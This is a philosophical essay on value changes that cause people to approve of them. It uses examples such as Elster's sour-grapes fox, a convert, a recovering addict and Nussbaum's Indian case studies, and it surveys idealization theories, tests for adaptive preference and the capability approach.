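# Self-ratifying value change: adaptive preferences, indoctrination and the limits of self-endorsement

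## Changes that make people approve of them

Some changes in a person's values also make the person approve of the change, whether or not it was a good one. This is a problem for relying on people's opinions about how their own values have changed, as several theories of well-being, consent and morality do in roughly this way. Those opinions seem to deserve weight because a person who has lived on both sides of a change seems well placed to judge it. Someone who has left a strict church, for example, can compare life before and after, and may be glad or sorry to have left.

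The social theorist Jon Elster used the fable of the fox and the grapes as a model of how preferences adapt. The fox fails to reach some grapes, decides they are sour, and stops wanting them. He has not tasted one, so he has learned nothing about how they taste. But if asked, he would say he was glad to have lost his appetite for them.

Or take a woman who left school at nine, married the man her parents chose, owns nothing in her own name and needs her husband's permission to visit her sister. She says she is content, and she means it. When a neighbour tells her about evening classes, she is not interested. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has written at length about this kind of contentment. Unlike the fox, the woman may never have had a different wish to give up.

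The convert did have earlier wishes. He goes to a weekend retreat run by a closed religious group, argues with the leaders and twice tries to leave. The group keeps him short of sleep and away from his friends. A year later he believes everything he once disputed, and he thanks the leaders for their persistence. He says that without it he would still be living in error.

Something close to this happened to Walter Rickett, an American Fulbright scholar whom the Chinese authorities jailed for espionage in July 1951. TIME's *The Man Who Came Back* reports that he came out certain that his captors had given him a unique opportunity to "think things over". In 1948 he had thought the Communists were wrong; after four years in prison, TIME reported, he considered his jailer right and his own country wrong. His case is less clear-cut than the invented one. The magazine's correspondent plainly disliked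 what he heard, doubted that "converted" was the right word, and described no struggle against the re-education. Rickett denied being a Communist, and people who have never been to prison also hold some of the views he now held, such as that the Chinese had a right to run their own country as they wished. An observer cannot tell from his confidence that he had thought the matter through whether he reached his views as those people did or through re-education.

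A heroin addict wants to be left alone, but a court sends her to a clinic. She argues with the staff and twice tries to leave. A year later she no longer wants the drug, has her children back, and thanks the clinic for ignoring her protests, saying she would otherwise be dead. Nearly everyone thinks this change was good, but her own view of it is much like the convert's view of conversion.

### Why theories appeal to improved people

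The simplest theory of what is good for people is that it is whatever they want. Few philosophers hold it, because people who are ignorant or mistaken can want things that would not benefit them and fail to want things that would. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives an example of each. A woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. A man has no desire for pineapple because he has never tried it, though he would love it.

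Theories that base a person's good on desire usually appeal to the desires the person would have after some improvement. An *idealization* is a procedure, real or imagined, that improves a person's information, reasoning or character so that the improved person's attitudes can serve as a standard. Sobel traces the modern versions to John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges, on which if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, leaving morality aside, that option does more for that person's well-being. He counts Sidgwick, Brandt, Rawls, Hare and Railton among the philosophers who developed or endorsed such accounts.

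In moral theory the improved person is an *ideal observer*, a well-informed judge whose approval determines which actions are right. *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (2006), which defends such theories, states that an action is right because the observer would approve of it, rather than the observer approving because the action is already right. Commentators have read Hume and Adam Smith this way, and Roderick Firth gave the view its best-known explicit defence. Its supporters disagree about what the observer must be like. Full information about the case is a common requirement, many supporters require omniscience, and the 2006 paper sketches a version in which the observer must also be virtuous.

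For a person's own good, the corresponding figure is the *ideal advisor*, an improved version of that person whose wishes for the actual person determine what is good for them. Norlin (1995), reviewing a critique of the idea by the philosopher Connie Rosati, puts the question as "What would my fully informed self, my 'Ideal Advisor,' have me pursue?" The advisor's wishes must be for the actual person because the two have different needs. Someone who is lost needs a map, for example, but their fully informed self does not. Railton's version, which *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes, therefore asks what the improved self would want the unimproved self to want if he were back in the unimproved self's situation. Theories of this type are called full-information theories when the improvement consists of full and vivid information. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated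 volition, a 2004 proposal about what an AI should act on, applies a similar device to humanity as a whole.

Idealization itself changes what a person wants. The idealized self has read more, imagined more vividly or reflected for longer, and has different desires as a result. Anyone who means to defer to that self needs some assurance that the process improved the person rather than merely changing them. An obvious way to get that assurance is to ask the idealized self.

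### The test, and who passes it

A person holds values *v* before a change and *v′* after it, and *T* is the process that changes *v* into *v′*. The person can judge *T* from the *earlier standpoint*, *v*, or the *later standpoint*, *v′*. *Self-endorsement* is the person's approval of *T* from the later standpoint. The test checks only for self-endorsement.

The addict and the convert both pass. The addict's old values (*v*) put heroin first, and after the clinic (*T*) her new values (*v′*) put her health and her children first. The convert's *v* included his independence and his old friends, and after the sleeplessness and isolation (*T*) his *v′* puts the doctrine above everything. Judged by their new values, the clinic rescued her and the leaders rescued him.

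Passing the test is easy because someone who holds *v′* wants the things that *v′* ranks highly, and *T* is why that person now pursues them. Judged by *v′*, then, *T* benefited the person, unless *v′* also contains something that counts against the way *T* worked. For example, a convert whose new faith values honesty may discover that the leaders lied to him, and may resent the lies while keeping the faith. He is then glad to hold *v′* but does not approve of *T*, so on a strict reading his conversion fails the test. The test therefore excludes indoctrination that leaves a person resentful of how it was done, but not indoctrination thorough enough to prevent that resentment.

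A *self-ratifying change* is a change in a person's values that causes the person to approve of it. The term is neutral and covers an addict's recovery as well as a conversion. *Value corruption* means a change in values for the worse, but the term doesn't specify the standard by which it is worse.

People often approve of a choice in hindsight without their values having changed. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman opens *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009) with a choice between spending the evening working on a paper and going to a film. She foresees that tomorrow she will be glad to have worked, and concludes that she should work. Here *v* and *v′* are the same, because her gladness would draw on values she already has. At the other extreme, she imagines a drug that warps her perceptions, so that she makes terrible choices and suffers serious harm from them, but is glad throughout that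 she took it. She quickly sets this case aside because the gladness would be unreasonable.

Harman's example of joining the Army Reserves is harder to set aside because her later approval would not rest on any false beliefs. She imagines that she does not mind being what others call lazy, and that she likes her tendency to challenge authority. Service would make her tougher and more respectful of authority, and it would also make her value these traits. Harman grants that the inference from "I'll be glad I enlisted" to "I should enlist" may look sound here, but she argues for a view on which it is not. If *T* has changed what a person cares about, correcting the person's beliefs may leave the approval unchanged.

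One might judge these changes by what the person thought beforehand. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, thinks it clear that a person's opinion before brainwashing counts for more than the opinion after it. That seems right about the convert. But the addict also objected beforehand, and if her earlier opinion outweighs her later one, the clinic wronged her. Perhaps, like many addicts, she was of two minds and part of her already wanted to be free of the drug, in which case her earlier values give treatment some support. But the convert may also have had doubts about his old life, and the group could have worked on those. As I have described the two cases, both people reject the change beforehand and approve of it afterward, so neither standpoint distinguishes the cases. The earlier standpoint also offers little help with the contented woman. Chwang makes the same point about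 children raised in a cult, who grow into its values and never have the chance to dissent.

### Approval as evidence and approval as ground

Someone who cites the addict's gratitude in favour of the clinic could mean that it is *evidence* that the change was good for her. She has known both lives, and she is probably right when she says the new one is better. Or they could mean that her approval is what makes the change good for her (its *ground*), in which case there is no further fact for her to be right or wrong about.

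People move between these claims without noticing. Gerald Dworkin, in a passage that Chwang quotes, describes parents' restrictions on a child as a "wager" on the child's later recognition of their wisdom. Recognition suggests that the restrictions were already wise and that the grown child's agreement is a sign of this. But Dworkin also speaks of what the child "will come to welcome", which can be read as saying that the later approval justifies the restrictions. Chwang himself argues that consent after the fact can make an intervention permissible, much as prior consent can. He distinguishes such consent from gratitude. If hoodlums knock a man out and he therefore misses a plane that explodes, he may be very glad that they did it and still demand compensation.

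In an analogy that Sobel discusses, the philosopher David Enoch compares idealizing desires to maintaining a watch. People clean a watch and charge its batteries because the time is independent of the watch, and a watch in good order tracks it better. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct, and this reason for maintaining the watch would disappear. Enoch concludes that philosophers who take idealized desires to constitute value have no good reason to idealize, unless they are openly revising our ordinary notion of value. Sobel replies that information has a different purpose, which is to give people an accurate understanding of what an option would be like, as when a careful taster cleanses the palate before choosing a favourite ice cream. Enoch responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

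Whichever side is right, the dispute bears directly on the convert. If his approval is evidence of what is good for him, we can ask whether the retreat made that evidence unreliable. Witnesses can be unreliable even when they are honest. *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (Harman 2015) discusses the worry that parents' testimony about parenthood is unreliable because they reflect on how glad they are that their children exist. If the convert's approval is instead what makes something good for him, we cannot sensibly ask whether it is reliable. Whatever he approves of after the retreat was good for him, and nothing the leaders did could count as tampering. Sobel's taster does not help much here, because the taster keeps the same palate and only learns more about the ice cream, whereas the retreat changed the convert's values.

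On the evidential reading, then, we need a reason to trust the convert's approval that does not come from the convert. A defender of the other reading needs to say which approvals can make a change good, without relying on those approvals to justify the answer. Both readings therefore need an *independent constraint*, a condition on value change that is not settled by the changed person's approval. The constraint can be *procedural*, restricting how the person came to hold the values, whatever they are, or *substantive*, restricting what the resulting values may be.

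Chwang relies on a procedural constraint when he says that brainwashing produces consent by bypassing the person's rational processes. He leaves the details open, and ordinary upbringing shows why they are hard to supply. Parents restrict their children and also instil the values that later lead those children, as adults, to approve of the restrictions.

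## Sour grapes: preferences that adapt to what is available

Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, explains the fox's change of heart as an escape from frustration. Wanting something one cannot have is painful, and the pain stops if the thing comes within reach or the person no longer wants it. A process that the person neither starts nor notices can end the desire by making the thing seem less worth having. Elster attributes this process to a drive that works "behind the back" of the person, who notices only that the thing has lost its appeal. An *adaptive preference* is one formed in this way.

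Adaptive preference formation usually lowers a person's opinion of what is out of reach, and Elster observes that it tends to overshoot. The fox would have stopped being frustrated if he had become indifferent to the grapes, but he comes to dislike them. Psychologists have tried to produce similar shifts in experiments on cognitive dissonance. Elster drew on that research, and just as much on history, economics and literature.

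### The question for utilitarians

Many utilitarians judge policies by the welfare they produce and measure welfare by how far people get what they want. Elster asks why people's wants should settle what is just if limits on their choices shaped those wants. On this view, the fox loses nothing if someone fences off the vineyard, since he thinks the grapes are sour. But he thinks so because he expected never to get any, so his lack of interest cannot justify the fence. Richard Holton, introducing the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes*, adds that if people's desires adapted to anything, every policy would satisfy them, and a utilitarian would have no reason to choose one over another.

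Elster's large-scale example is the Industrial Revolution in Britain. In a 1982 version of the argument, he compares three societies: a pre-industrial one, the industrial one that replaced it, and a possible one in which the benefits of industry are greater or reach more people. He supposes that pre-industrial people like their own society best. Industrialisation then raises their aspirations, so they rank the improved industrial society first, the actual one second and the pre-industrial one last.

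Suppose that people with their old preferences get 10 units of satisfaction from the old society and would get 6 from the industrial one. With their new preferences, they get 8 from the industrial society and would get 3 from the old one and 12 from the improved one. They are less satisfied than before, with 8 units instead of 10, but they would hate to go back. Before the change, people would have said they were better off without industry, but afterward they would say the opposite.

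A utilitarian who can only rank outcomes, without adding up satisfaction, has no basis here for preferring either society. One who adds up satisfaction must recommend the old society, because 10 is more than 8. Elster finds this unacceptable. He thinks industrialisation released people from wants that had shrunk to fit their circumstances, and that a gain in autonomy must sometimes outweigh a loss of satisfaction. He suggests that otherwise large doses of tranquillisers would be a respectable way to solve social problems.

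Mongin (1991) objects in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy* that the example gives pre-industrial people preferences about a society they had never seen. A utilitarian who compares only the 10 with the 8 needs much less information. The objection applies less to the fox, because he wanted the grapes before he gave up on them.

### Changes that resemble adaptation

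Circumstances always influence what people want, and Elster does not object to that in general. He distinguishes adaptation from several other changes that can produce the same preference.

In *character planning*, people deliberately reshape their desires, often to fit what is possible. A woman who will never sing well enough for the opera might decide to stop minding, join a choir and teach herself to care about that instead. Stoics and Buddhists have developed methods for doing this. Elster regards the resulting wants as the person's own, and he is willing to call someone free even if she has taught herself to want only what she can get. He also expects the planner to end up better off than the fox, because planners tend to value what they have more highly rather than only devaluing what they lack, as the fox does.

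People also learn what an option is like by trying it. If the fox had eaten the grapes and found them sour, he would still refuse them after someone lowered the vine, whereas an adapted preference may disappear as soon as the option returns. Habits persist too, so persistence is a less reliable sign that a preference was learned this way. Mongin, summarising Elster's classification, mentions a farmer who returns to the countryside full of nostalgia after working in the city. The farmer may know what is best for him because he has tried both, or he may just be addicted to country life.

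*Precommitment* changes a person's options but not their desires. Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows he will want to follow the sirens. Some cases are mixed. A soldier who asks for a posting to the front may want only to put himself where he has to fight, but he may also hope that combat will make him braver, in which case he is using adaptation for character planning.

Elster does not consider people's remaining wants fully autonomous if someone has conditioned them to give up the wants they cannot satisfy. He takes the same view of wants that have adapted unnoticed. Nobody manipulated the fox, so he has no one to blame for the change in his wants, whereas the convert can blame the leaders of his group.

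The fable conflates a change of desire with a change of belief. The fox wrongly declares the grapes sour. As Holton points out in his preface to *Sour Grapes*, the fox could have stopped wanting them without making any claim about them, and then he would have made no mistake. Strictly speaking, only the loss of desire is an adaptive preference. This matters when we decide how much weight to give the fox's approval, because tasting the grapes could correct his belief, but a fox who has simply stopped wanting them has no false belief to correct.

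Some people have the opposite problem and want whatever they do not have. Elster calls such preferences counteradaptive and takes an extreme case from the economist von Weizsäcker. A person obsessed with novelty accepts a series of changes that together destroy him. He would approve of each change, because it is an improvement by the preferences that the previous one induced.

### Elster's tests

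Elster admits that he cannot define an autonomous want. He can list many mechanisms that undermine autonomy, but he will not claim that every want unaffected by them is autonomous. He offers tests only for adaptation.

One test concerns freedom to do otherwise. If a woman wants to stay at home, is free either to stay or to leave, and knows this, then necessity cannot be what shapes her want. Elster asks only whether she is free to act otherwise, not whether she was free to want something else, which would be much harder to establish. If she is not free to leave, he looks for weaker evidence in her other wants. If she openly wants many things she cannot have, her wants probably don't shrink to fit her options. He is more suspicious when she has few options, or when the thing she likes best in the whole world happens to be among them.

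Under Elster's *no-reversal condition*, a change in a person's options should not reverse any of their strict preferences. Let S₁ and S₂ be the sets of options open to the person at two different times, and write xPᵢy to mean that the person strictly prefers x to y when the options are Sᵢ. The condition is that for no x and y should both xP₁y and yP₂x hold. A strict preference may still become indifference, and indifference may become a strict preference. For example, if a fox prefers raspberries to strawberries, giving up on grapes gives him no reason to start preferring strawberries.

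Elster gives the example of a free civilian who thinks he would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard. Once in the camp, he comes to prefer being a guard even to being a free civilian, and he ranks being a prisoner last. If he had instead become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment, while still preferring both to being a guard, Elster would have taken this as evidence of Stoic self-mastery.

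Consider how the tests would apply to a violinist who can either play in her city's orchestra or teach, and who prefers to play. The orchestra closes. Three years later it reopens and offers her the old seat. Her ranking might develop in any of these ways:

| Before the closure | While the orchestra is closed | After it reopens | No-reversal condition | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
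| Playing | Playing | Playing | Satisfied | No adaptation |
| Playing | Indifferent | Playing | Satisfied | Character planning, or a mild adaptation |
| Playing | Teaching | Playing | Violated | Adaptation to each set of options in turn |
| Playing | Teaching | Teaching | Violated | Learning, habit, or an adaptation that has lasted |

While the orchestra is closed, the freedom test cannot rule out that her wish not to play is adaptive, because she is not free to play. If the wish disappears when the orchestra returns, her ranking has changed with her options both times, as adaptation would predict. Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, offers another explanation for such quick recoveries. People who cannot have something may habitually dwell on its faults while still wanting it, then admit that they want it once it becomes available.

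If she turns the seat down, the tests give different results. She violates the no-reversal condition because she has reversed a strict preference, though she may simply have discovered in the classroom that she loves teaching. Under the freedom test, necessity is not shaping her want, because she is now free to play, knows it, and does not want to. That seems too generous, since a preference she formed when she had no choice could survive from habit after the choice came back. The no-reversal condition can also be too lenient, since a violinist who drifts into indifference without noticing satisfies it as easily as one who has trained herself to be indifferent. Elster proposes the condition only "quite tentatively".

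Mongin found a similar conflict in the Industrial Revolution example. The industrial population's favourite society is unavailable to it, which suggests that its preferences have not adapted. But people once preferred the old society to the industrial one and now prefer the industrial one, which violates the no-reversal condition.

The convert also passes the freedom test if his group now lets him leave and he still wants to stay. Elster would accept this. He claims only that a want that passes the test is not adaptive, and he grants that other "disreputable psychic mechanisms" may have produced it.

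### What makes the process defective

Even a reliable test for adaptation would not explain what is wrong with adaptation. Elster argues that it undermines autonomy. But Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, points out that Elster understands autonomy as whatever is left after removing the wants that came from bad mechanisms. Elster therefore cannot use autonomy to explain why adaptation is one of the bad mechanisms.

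Colburn also finds that Elster distinguishes the fox from the Stoic in several different ways. Sometimes Elster calls the fox's change purely causal, but the Stoic's training has causes too. (On this contrast, Colburn refers readers to Tore Sandven's critical two-part article on Elster's concept, *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality* (1999).) Sometimes Elster seems to care most that the change is unconscious. That test would count far too many changes as defective, since people rarely set out to become hungry or sleepy. Colburn thinks Rickard (1995), in *Sour Grapes, Rational Desires and Objective Consequentialism*, is among those who mistake typical features of adaptation, such as overshooting, for defining ones.

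Elster also writes that drives shape the fox's preferences, whereas the Stoic's preferences about what to prefer shape his. Colburn replies with an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A wife wants to have only obedient desires, and this wish unconsciously suppresses her reluctance to wash the dishes. Her preferences about what to prefer shape her other desires, as the Stoic's do. But she may have acquired them because her society offers so little to independent women, in which case they are themselves adaptive.

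Bovens (1992), in *Sour Grapes and Character Planning*, looks instead at the preferences a person ends up with. He argues that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences and that sour grapes does not. On Colburn's account, a typical planner can adjust the reasons for a ranking as well as the ranking itself, while the fox changes his attitude to particular things without thinking about what makes things of that kind desirable. For instance, he still believes that ripe, sweet fruit is worth having and has no reason to make an exception of this bunch.

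The missing reason suggests that something has gone wrong, but a more thorough adaptation would hide the problem. If the fox lost his taste for sweet things altogether, his preferences would be coherent again. Colburn sets Bovens's proposal aside, agreeing with David Zimmerman's objection that it overlooks important variants of adaptation because it focuses on the content of preferences. *The Desire Machine*, a paper on desire-based theories of well-being, adds that coherence is too easy to achieve, since a person with no desires has it perfectly.

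Colburn thinks adaptation is defective because the explanation of the preference is *covert*, meaning that it has to stay hidden from the person in order to be the explanation. He borrows an example from Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice-cream advertising during a film. People in the audience come to want ice cream, and as far as they can tell they want it because it is good. They would not sincerely give the flashed frames as their reason. This is different from never having thought about one's reasons. A scientist who chose cancer research over a career as a pianist may never have weighed the two, but she could explain the choice if someone asked, and Colburn counts it as her own.

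Colburn thinks autonomy consists in deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. An outsider explaining a person's commitment will usually mention the person's own reasons for it. If the person joined a cult after being brainwashed, the outsider will ignore her story about seeing the light, and Colburn concludes that she has not decided for herself. Character planning is never covert, because planners know what they are trying to do, even when they choose hidden methods. For example, someone who has failed to change by his own efforts may hire an expert in covert persuasion to work on him.

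Colburn argues that the explanation *has* to stay hidden, even though some of the audience would still want ice cream if the cinema told them what it had done. Their desire would then have a new explanation. Some people would find reasons of their own for wanting ice cream, and others would disown the desire and experience it as a craving.

This works well for the fox who believes that the grapes are sour. He cannot keep citing their sourness once he realises that he believes in it only because he could not reach them. It works less well for the fox whose appetite has faded. He can say that he stopped wanting the grapes because he could not have them, and that explanation still holds once he is aware of it.

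### The case for wanting what one can have

People often give this explanation openly, and Breakey argues that it is usually a good one. He calls the change *Hellenistic adaptation*, after the Stoics and Epicureans, who taught that it is unwise to hold on to desires one is unlikely to satisfy. Such desires lead to disappointment, and to anxiety long before it. They take up time and effort that could go toward satisfying other desires. They also give other people power since, as Epictetus put it, whoever can grant or withhold what a person wants is that person's master.

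Breakey thinks Elster overstated the difference between a Stoic regimen and an unnoticed drive, since much ordinary adjustment lies between them. Someone who burns old photographs, or tells himself to get over a former lover, is working on his own desires without philosophical training. Breakey counts even largely unconscious changes as Hellenistic adaptation, provided the person is aware at some level that the pursuit is failing and has no reason to expect better. On this view, the fox goes wrong by moving from "I would do better not to want those grapes", which may be true, to "those grapes are not worth wanting", for which he has no evidence.

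Given that distinction, Breakey thinks that an adapted preference gives others good reason to respect what a person consents to or refuses, but is a poor basis for deciding what opportunities anyone else should have. If the contented woman from the previous section does not want to attend evening classes, her neighbours should not force her to, but they also should not cancel the classes or assume that her daughters would be equally uninterested. Amartya Sen and Nussbaum, whose cases of deprivation come next, doubt that contentment like hers deserves even this much weight.

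Donald Bruckner, whose argument Breakey takes up, gives less importance to where a preference came from. He considers an adaptive preference rational if the person would endorse it after examining it. She need not have acquired it autonomously, as long as she could autonomously keep it. Breakey gives the example of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her. Now an adult and free of them, she loves the game. Stopping her from playing would harm her, however badly her parents behaved.

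Amy's case shows that a bad origin is not enough to discredit a preference. But Bruckner's test is self-endorsement with reflection added, and the result depends on what the reflection includes. Breakey expects people to reject adaptations that rest on mistakes. He quotes Epictetus on fourteen-year-old girls who see that men value them only for pleasure, and so put all their hopes into adorning themselves. They would presumably reconsider if they knew what other kinds of happiness were open to them. But someone has to supply that knowledge, and full-information theories, which require it, have their own difficulties. The girls would also have to judge the alternatives by standards that had not themselves adapted.

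*The Desire Machine* shows how far the argument for easily satisfied desires could go by imagining a machine that alters people's brains so that they want everything that happens. Nothing frustrates them any more, and they stop trying to change anything. If easily satisfied desires are better than ones that are hard to satisfy, then desires that events have already satisfied are best of all. Users would certainly favour the machine once it had changed their desires. Their old desires would count against it, but old desires count against almost any change, including growing up. The paper concludes that we can explain what is wrong with the machine only if some things are more worth wanting than others, whatever a person actually wants.

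Breakey could reply that the Stoics lived actively and took satisfaction from striving well, whether or not they succeeded. This reply distinguishes a Stoic from a user of the machine by assuming that an active life is better than a lethargic one, but the machine's users would disagree.

### If the fox learned the cause

If the fox learned why he had lost his appetite for the grapes, he might no longer be glad about it, depending on how he lost it. If he was glad because he thought the grapes were sour, he would learn that he had no reason to think so, and would lose his reason to be glad. If he had only been dwelling on their faults, he might admit that he had wanted them all along.

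But the fox might also say that he did stop wanting the grapes because he could not reach them, that he did not notice it happening, and that he is glad it happened, because wanting them made him miserable. He has no false belief about grapes, and he now knows why his preference changed. On Colburn's account, his preference now has a new explanation that he knows, so it may no longer be covert. He passes Bruckner's test, and Breakey would probably call him wise. Elster can still object that the fox did not bring about the change himself. But the fox now gives the same reason for his preference as a Stoic would, and it isn't obvious why it should matter so much that the Stoic gave it earlier.

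One reason for caution is that the fox's shrug may have the same source as his lost appetite. An animal that cannot bear frustration has a motive to approve of whatever relieved it. Similarly, the wife's wish to be obedient in Friedman's example may itself be an adaptation. Explaining this to the fox might not change his response.

Lowering the vine would not settle the matter either. If the fox then eats the grapes, his preference has changed with his options, but a sensible Stoic's might change too, since the reason for not wanting them is gone. If the fox leaves them alone, he passes the freedom test, but habit could still explain his choice. The contented woman might give the same answer as the fox if someone told her why evening classes do not interest her. Even this imperfect test would be harder to run on her, because someone would first have to make her free to go.

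## Contentment under deprivation

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argues that people who have long had very little adjust their desires to what seems possible, so their satisfaction understates how badly off they are. He writes that our sense of what is possible affects "what we dare to desire and what we are pained not to get". Ingrid Robeyns quotes this in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, along with Sen's example of a hungry, sick and homeless person who has learned to expect little and so can still rank high on happiness.

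Sen also cites a health survey that a public health institute carried out near Calcutta in 1944, when Bengal had just been through a famine. Asked how healthy they were, 45.6% of the widowers answered "ill" or "indifferent". Only 2.5% of the widows did, and none chose "indifferent". Yet widows were especially deprived in both nutrition and health. Nussbaum retells the survey in *Women and Human Development* and adds that privileged people can also adapt to their advantages, so that someone used to being looked after may feel unusually discontented when the caregiver is gone.

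The survey is better evidence of what people report than of what they want. A widow who called her health good may still have wanted more to eat, or may not have wanted to complain to a stranger. As Nussbaum describes it, the contrast also rests on the general condition of widows rather than on medical examinations of the women who answered.

Other evidence is mixed. Robeyns describes Tania Burchardt's study of British people born in 1970, which found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education chose to do so. This finding concerns choices rather than contentment, and some of the teenagers may have left because their families needed another wage. David Clark, reviewing the question for development studies, found only limited support for the claim that poor people adapt, and thought the evidence hard to interpret.

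### Nussbaum's argument

Nussbaum uses cases from India to build on Sen's work. One woman, Vasanti, stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but she seems to have regarded it as something women put up with because they depend on men. She did not think of it as a violation of her rights. She eventually left, and she now helps other battered women go to the police.

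Jayamma worked at a brick kiln where women did heavier work than men for less pay and could not be promoted. Her husband spent his earnings on himself, while she supported the children and did all the housework. According to Nussbaum, none of this seemed wrong to Jayamma.

In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum talked with severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government consciousness-raising programme arrived, they apparently did not consider themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. Afterward they protested to the local government, asking for clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

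Nussbaum's argument from these cases runs roughly as follows:

1. Habit, fear, low expectations and injustice can deform people's preferences, so that they want no more than they have.
2. Satisfying deformed preferences does not make a person's life go well.
3. So preference satisfaction cannot be the measure of how people are doing, or the basis for deciding what a society owes them.
4. Correcting the preferences first does not solve the problem, unless the correction already relies on a view of what is good for people.
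5. So we need a standard that does not depend on those preferences.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Nussbaum defends it by pointing out, as Sen does, that going without adequate food matters in itself, whether or not the person minds. If someone found a reliable way to make people content with almost nothing, we would still have to ask whether those people should have more.

The fourth premise is a reply to utilitarians such as the economist John Harsanyi, who would count only a person's "true" preferences, meaning those the person would have with all the relevant facts, after careful reasoning, in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Nussbaum asks what that state of mind is. Vasanti was afraid of her husband and Jayamma had grown used to inequality, so presumably neither was in it. But if that state of mind requires freedom from fear and a sense of one's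 own worth, Harsanyi has added his own values to a procedure that was supposed to be neutral.

Nussbaum makes the same point with videos by members of SEWA, an organisation of self-employed women in India. Seeing a vegetable seller make films, or poor women train as health workers, gives the women who watch the confidence to try new things. Other videos could teach women to stay indoors or to believe that they were made for abuse. She thinks we count only the first kind as correcting the viewers' preferences because we already hold that self-respect and economic independence are good.

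Nussbaum is mainly concerned with political principles that a constitution might guarantee. She thinks the argument also rules out using preferences to measure quality of life, but she does not claim that governments should overrule people's private choices.

### The capability list

Nussbaum's alternative standard is a list of central human capabilities. A *capability* is a real opportunity to do or be something, and a *functioning* is actually doing or being it. Someone with plenty of food who decides to fast has the capability to be well nourished, but someone who is starving does not. The list has ten headings:

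- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason
- affiliation with other people
- relations with other species
- play
- control over one's political and material environment

She wants governments to secure the capabilities and leave people to decide whether to use them. A woman may choose a traditional life at home, but her willingness to do without the vote does not justify denying it to her.

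Nussbaum's justification for the list starts from an intuitive idea of a life worthy of human dignity. She tests the list by what the philosopher John Rawls called *reflective equilibrium*, adjusting general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. People's desires have a smaller part. She thinks it counts in favour of the list if people from many cultures would choose it when they are informed, free from intimidation and able to speak as equals.

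These discussions have changed Nussbaum's mind. Earlier versions of her list included little about property, which she associated with American libertarians who opposed redistribution. She gave property a much more prominent place after women in India told her how much it mattered to them to hold land in their own names. She added relations with other species because Scandinavian participants insisted that no life could be fully human without them. Some South Asian participants disliked animals and thought the item a romantic distraction from human suffering. She keeps it on the list but considers the question unresolved.

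A sceptic could object that the conditions for these discussions, such as equality and freedom from fear, closely resemble items on the list, so the people deciding whether to approve the list would already live by it. Nussbaum acknowledges the resemblance and raises a similar objection herself. If desires are so easy to shape, any political system could justify itself by the desires it has produced. She replies that culture does not shape desire completely. No argument can persuade hungry people that they are not hungry, and she thinks desires for health, security, movement and the use of reason are also fairly permanent. That seems more plausible for food than for some other items. She therefore rests her case mainly on the independent argument from dignity and treats desire as supporting evidence.

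### People who never wanted more

Unlike Elster's fox, some of the people Nussbaum and Sen include have never wanted more than they have, because nobody suggested that they could have it. Elster's no-reversal condition does not help with someone who has had the same few options since childhood, and such a person has no lost desire to recover.

Nussbaum also leaves out many people whom Elster's account would include. As a child, she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and she gave this up when she saw what she could achieve. Her change of heart had the same structure as the fox's, but she thinks it was probably good for her. In her view, Elster needs an account of what people have a right to expect in order to explain why it was bad for people under feudalism to stop hoping for political equality.

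Elster's distinction between adaptation and deliberate manipulation is harder to draw in the cases that interest Nussbaum. She quotes John Stuart Mill's claim that men want in a woman "not a forced slave but a willing one", and have used the whole of education to make women willing. A girl brought up in such a society may adjust to her circumstances without noticing, but if Mill is right, men arranged those circumstances partly to make her adjust.

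Nussbaum doubts that a better set of preferences always lies beneath the deformed ones. She discusses a story by Rabindranath Tagore in which a man watches his family mistreat his wife. He loves her and knows that he could save her by taking her away, but he obeys his father and she dies. At first he calls his love his true feeling and his obedience mere habit, but then he recognises that the habits are part of him too. Nussbaum concludes that some people may have no autonomous self underneath.

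This makes it harder to interpret what happened in Andhra Pradesh. When Nussbaum asked the women what the programme had changed most, they answered together, "We are cleaner now." They were judging the change by standards of cleanliness that the programme had encouraged, much as the convert judges his conversion by the doctrine he learned at the retreat. Nussbaum knows that critics accuse feminists of brainwashing women in this way. Her answer depends on the list. Clean water and health are good for people, she argues, so teaching people to want them is an improvement.

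### Would they take something better?

In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017), the philosopher H. E. Baber rejects the first premise for most of these cases. Baber thinks the women's preferences were never deformed, and that the women chose the least bad of the few options they had because they expected no better ones.

The argument depends on distinguishing preference from desire. Baber thinks Nussbaum and Elster understand desire as something a person feels, such as a craving, which people can lose when there is no hope of satisfying it. A preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another after due deliberation and with all the relevant information. Baber gives the example of a dieter who has stopped craving cheese but would still eat it if it were not fattening. The dieter no longer desires cheese but still prefers it to tofu. In the same way, the fox preferred the grapes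 all along, which is why he jumps for them when they come within reach.

Baber suggests these rankings for Nussbaum's two main cases:

| Rank | Jayamma | Vasanti |
|---|---|---|
| First | A better job, without frustration | A home and basic necessities, without beatings |
| Second | Her current job, without frustration | A home and basic necessities, with occasional beatings |
| Third | Her current job, with frustration | No home or basic necessities, and no beatings |

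Neither woman thought she could get her first choice, so each settled for her second. Jayamma avoided pointless frustration. Vasanti put up with beatings because she believed the alternative was homelessness, and she left when it turned out that her own family would take her back. This reading fits Nussbaum's introduction, *Feminism and International Development*, where she writes that an abused wife's own family will probably refuse to take her back, that she probably lacks the skills to get a job, and that the law takes little interest in her.

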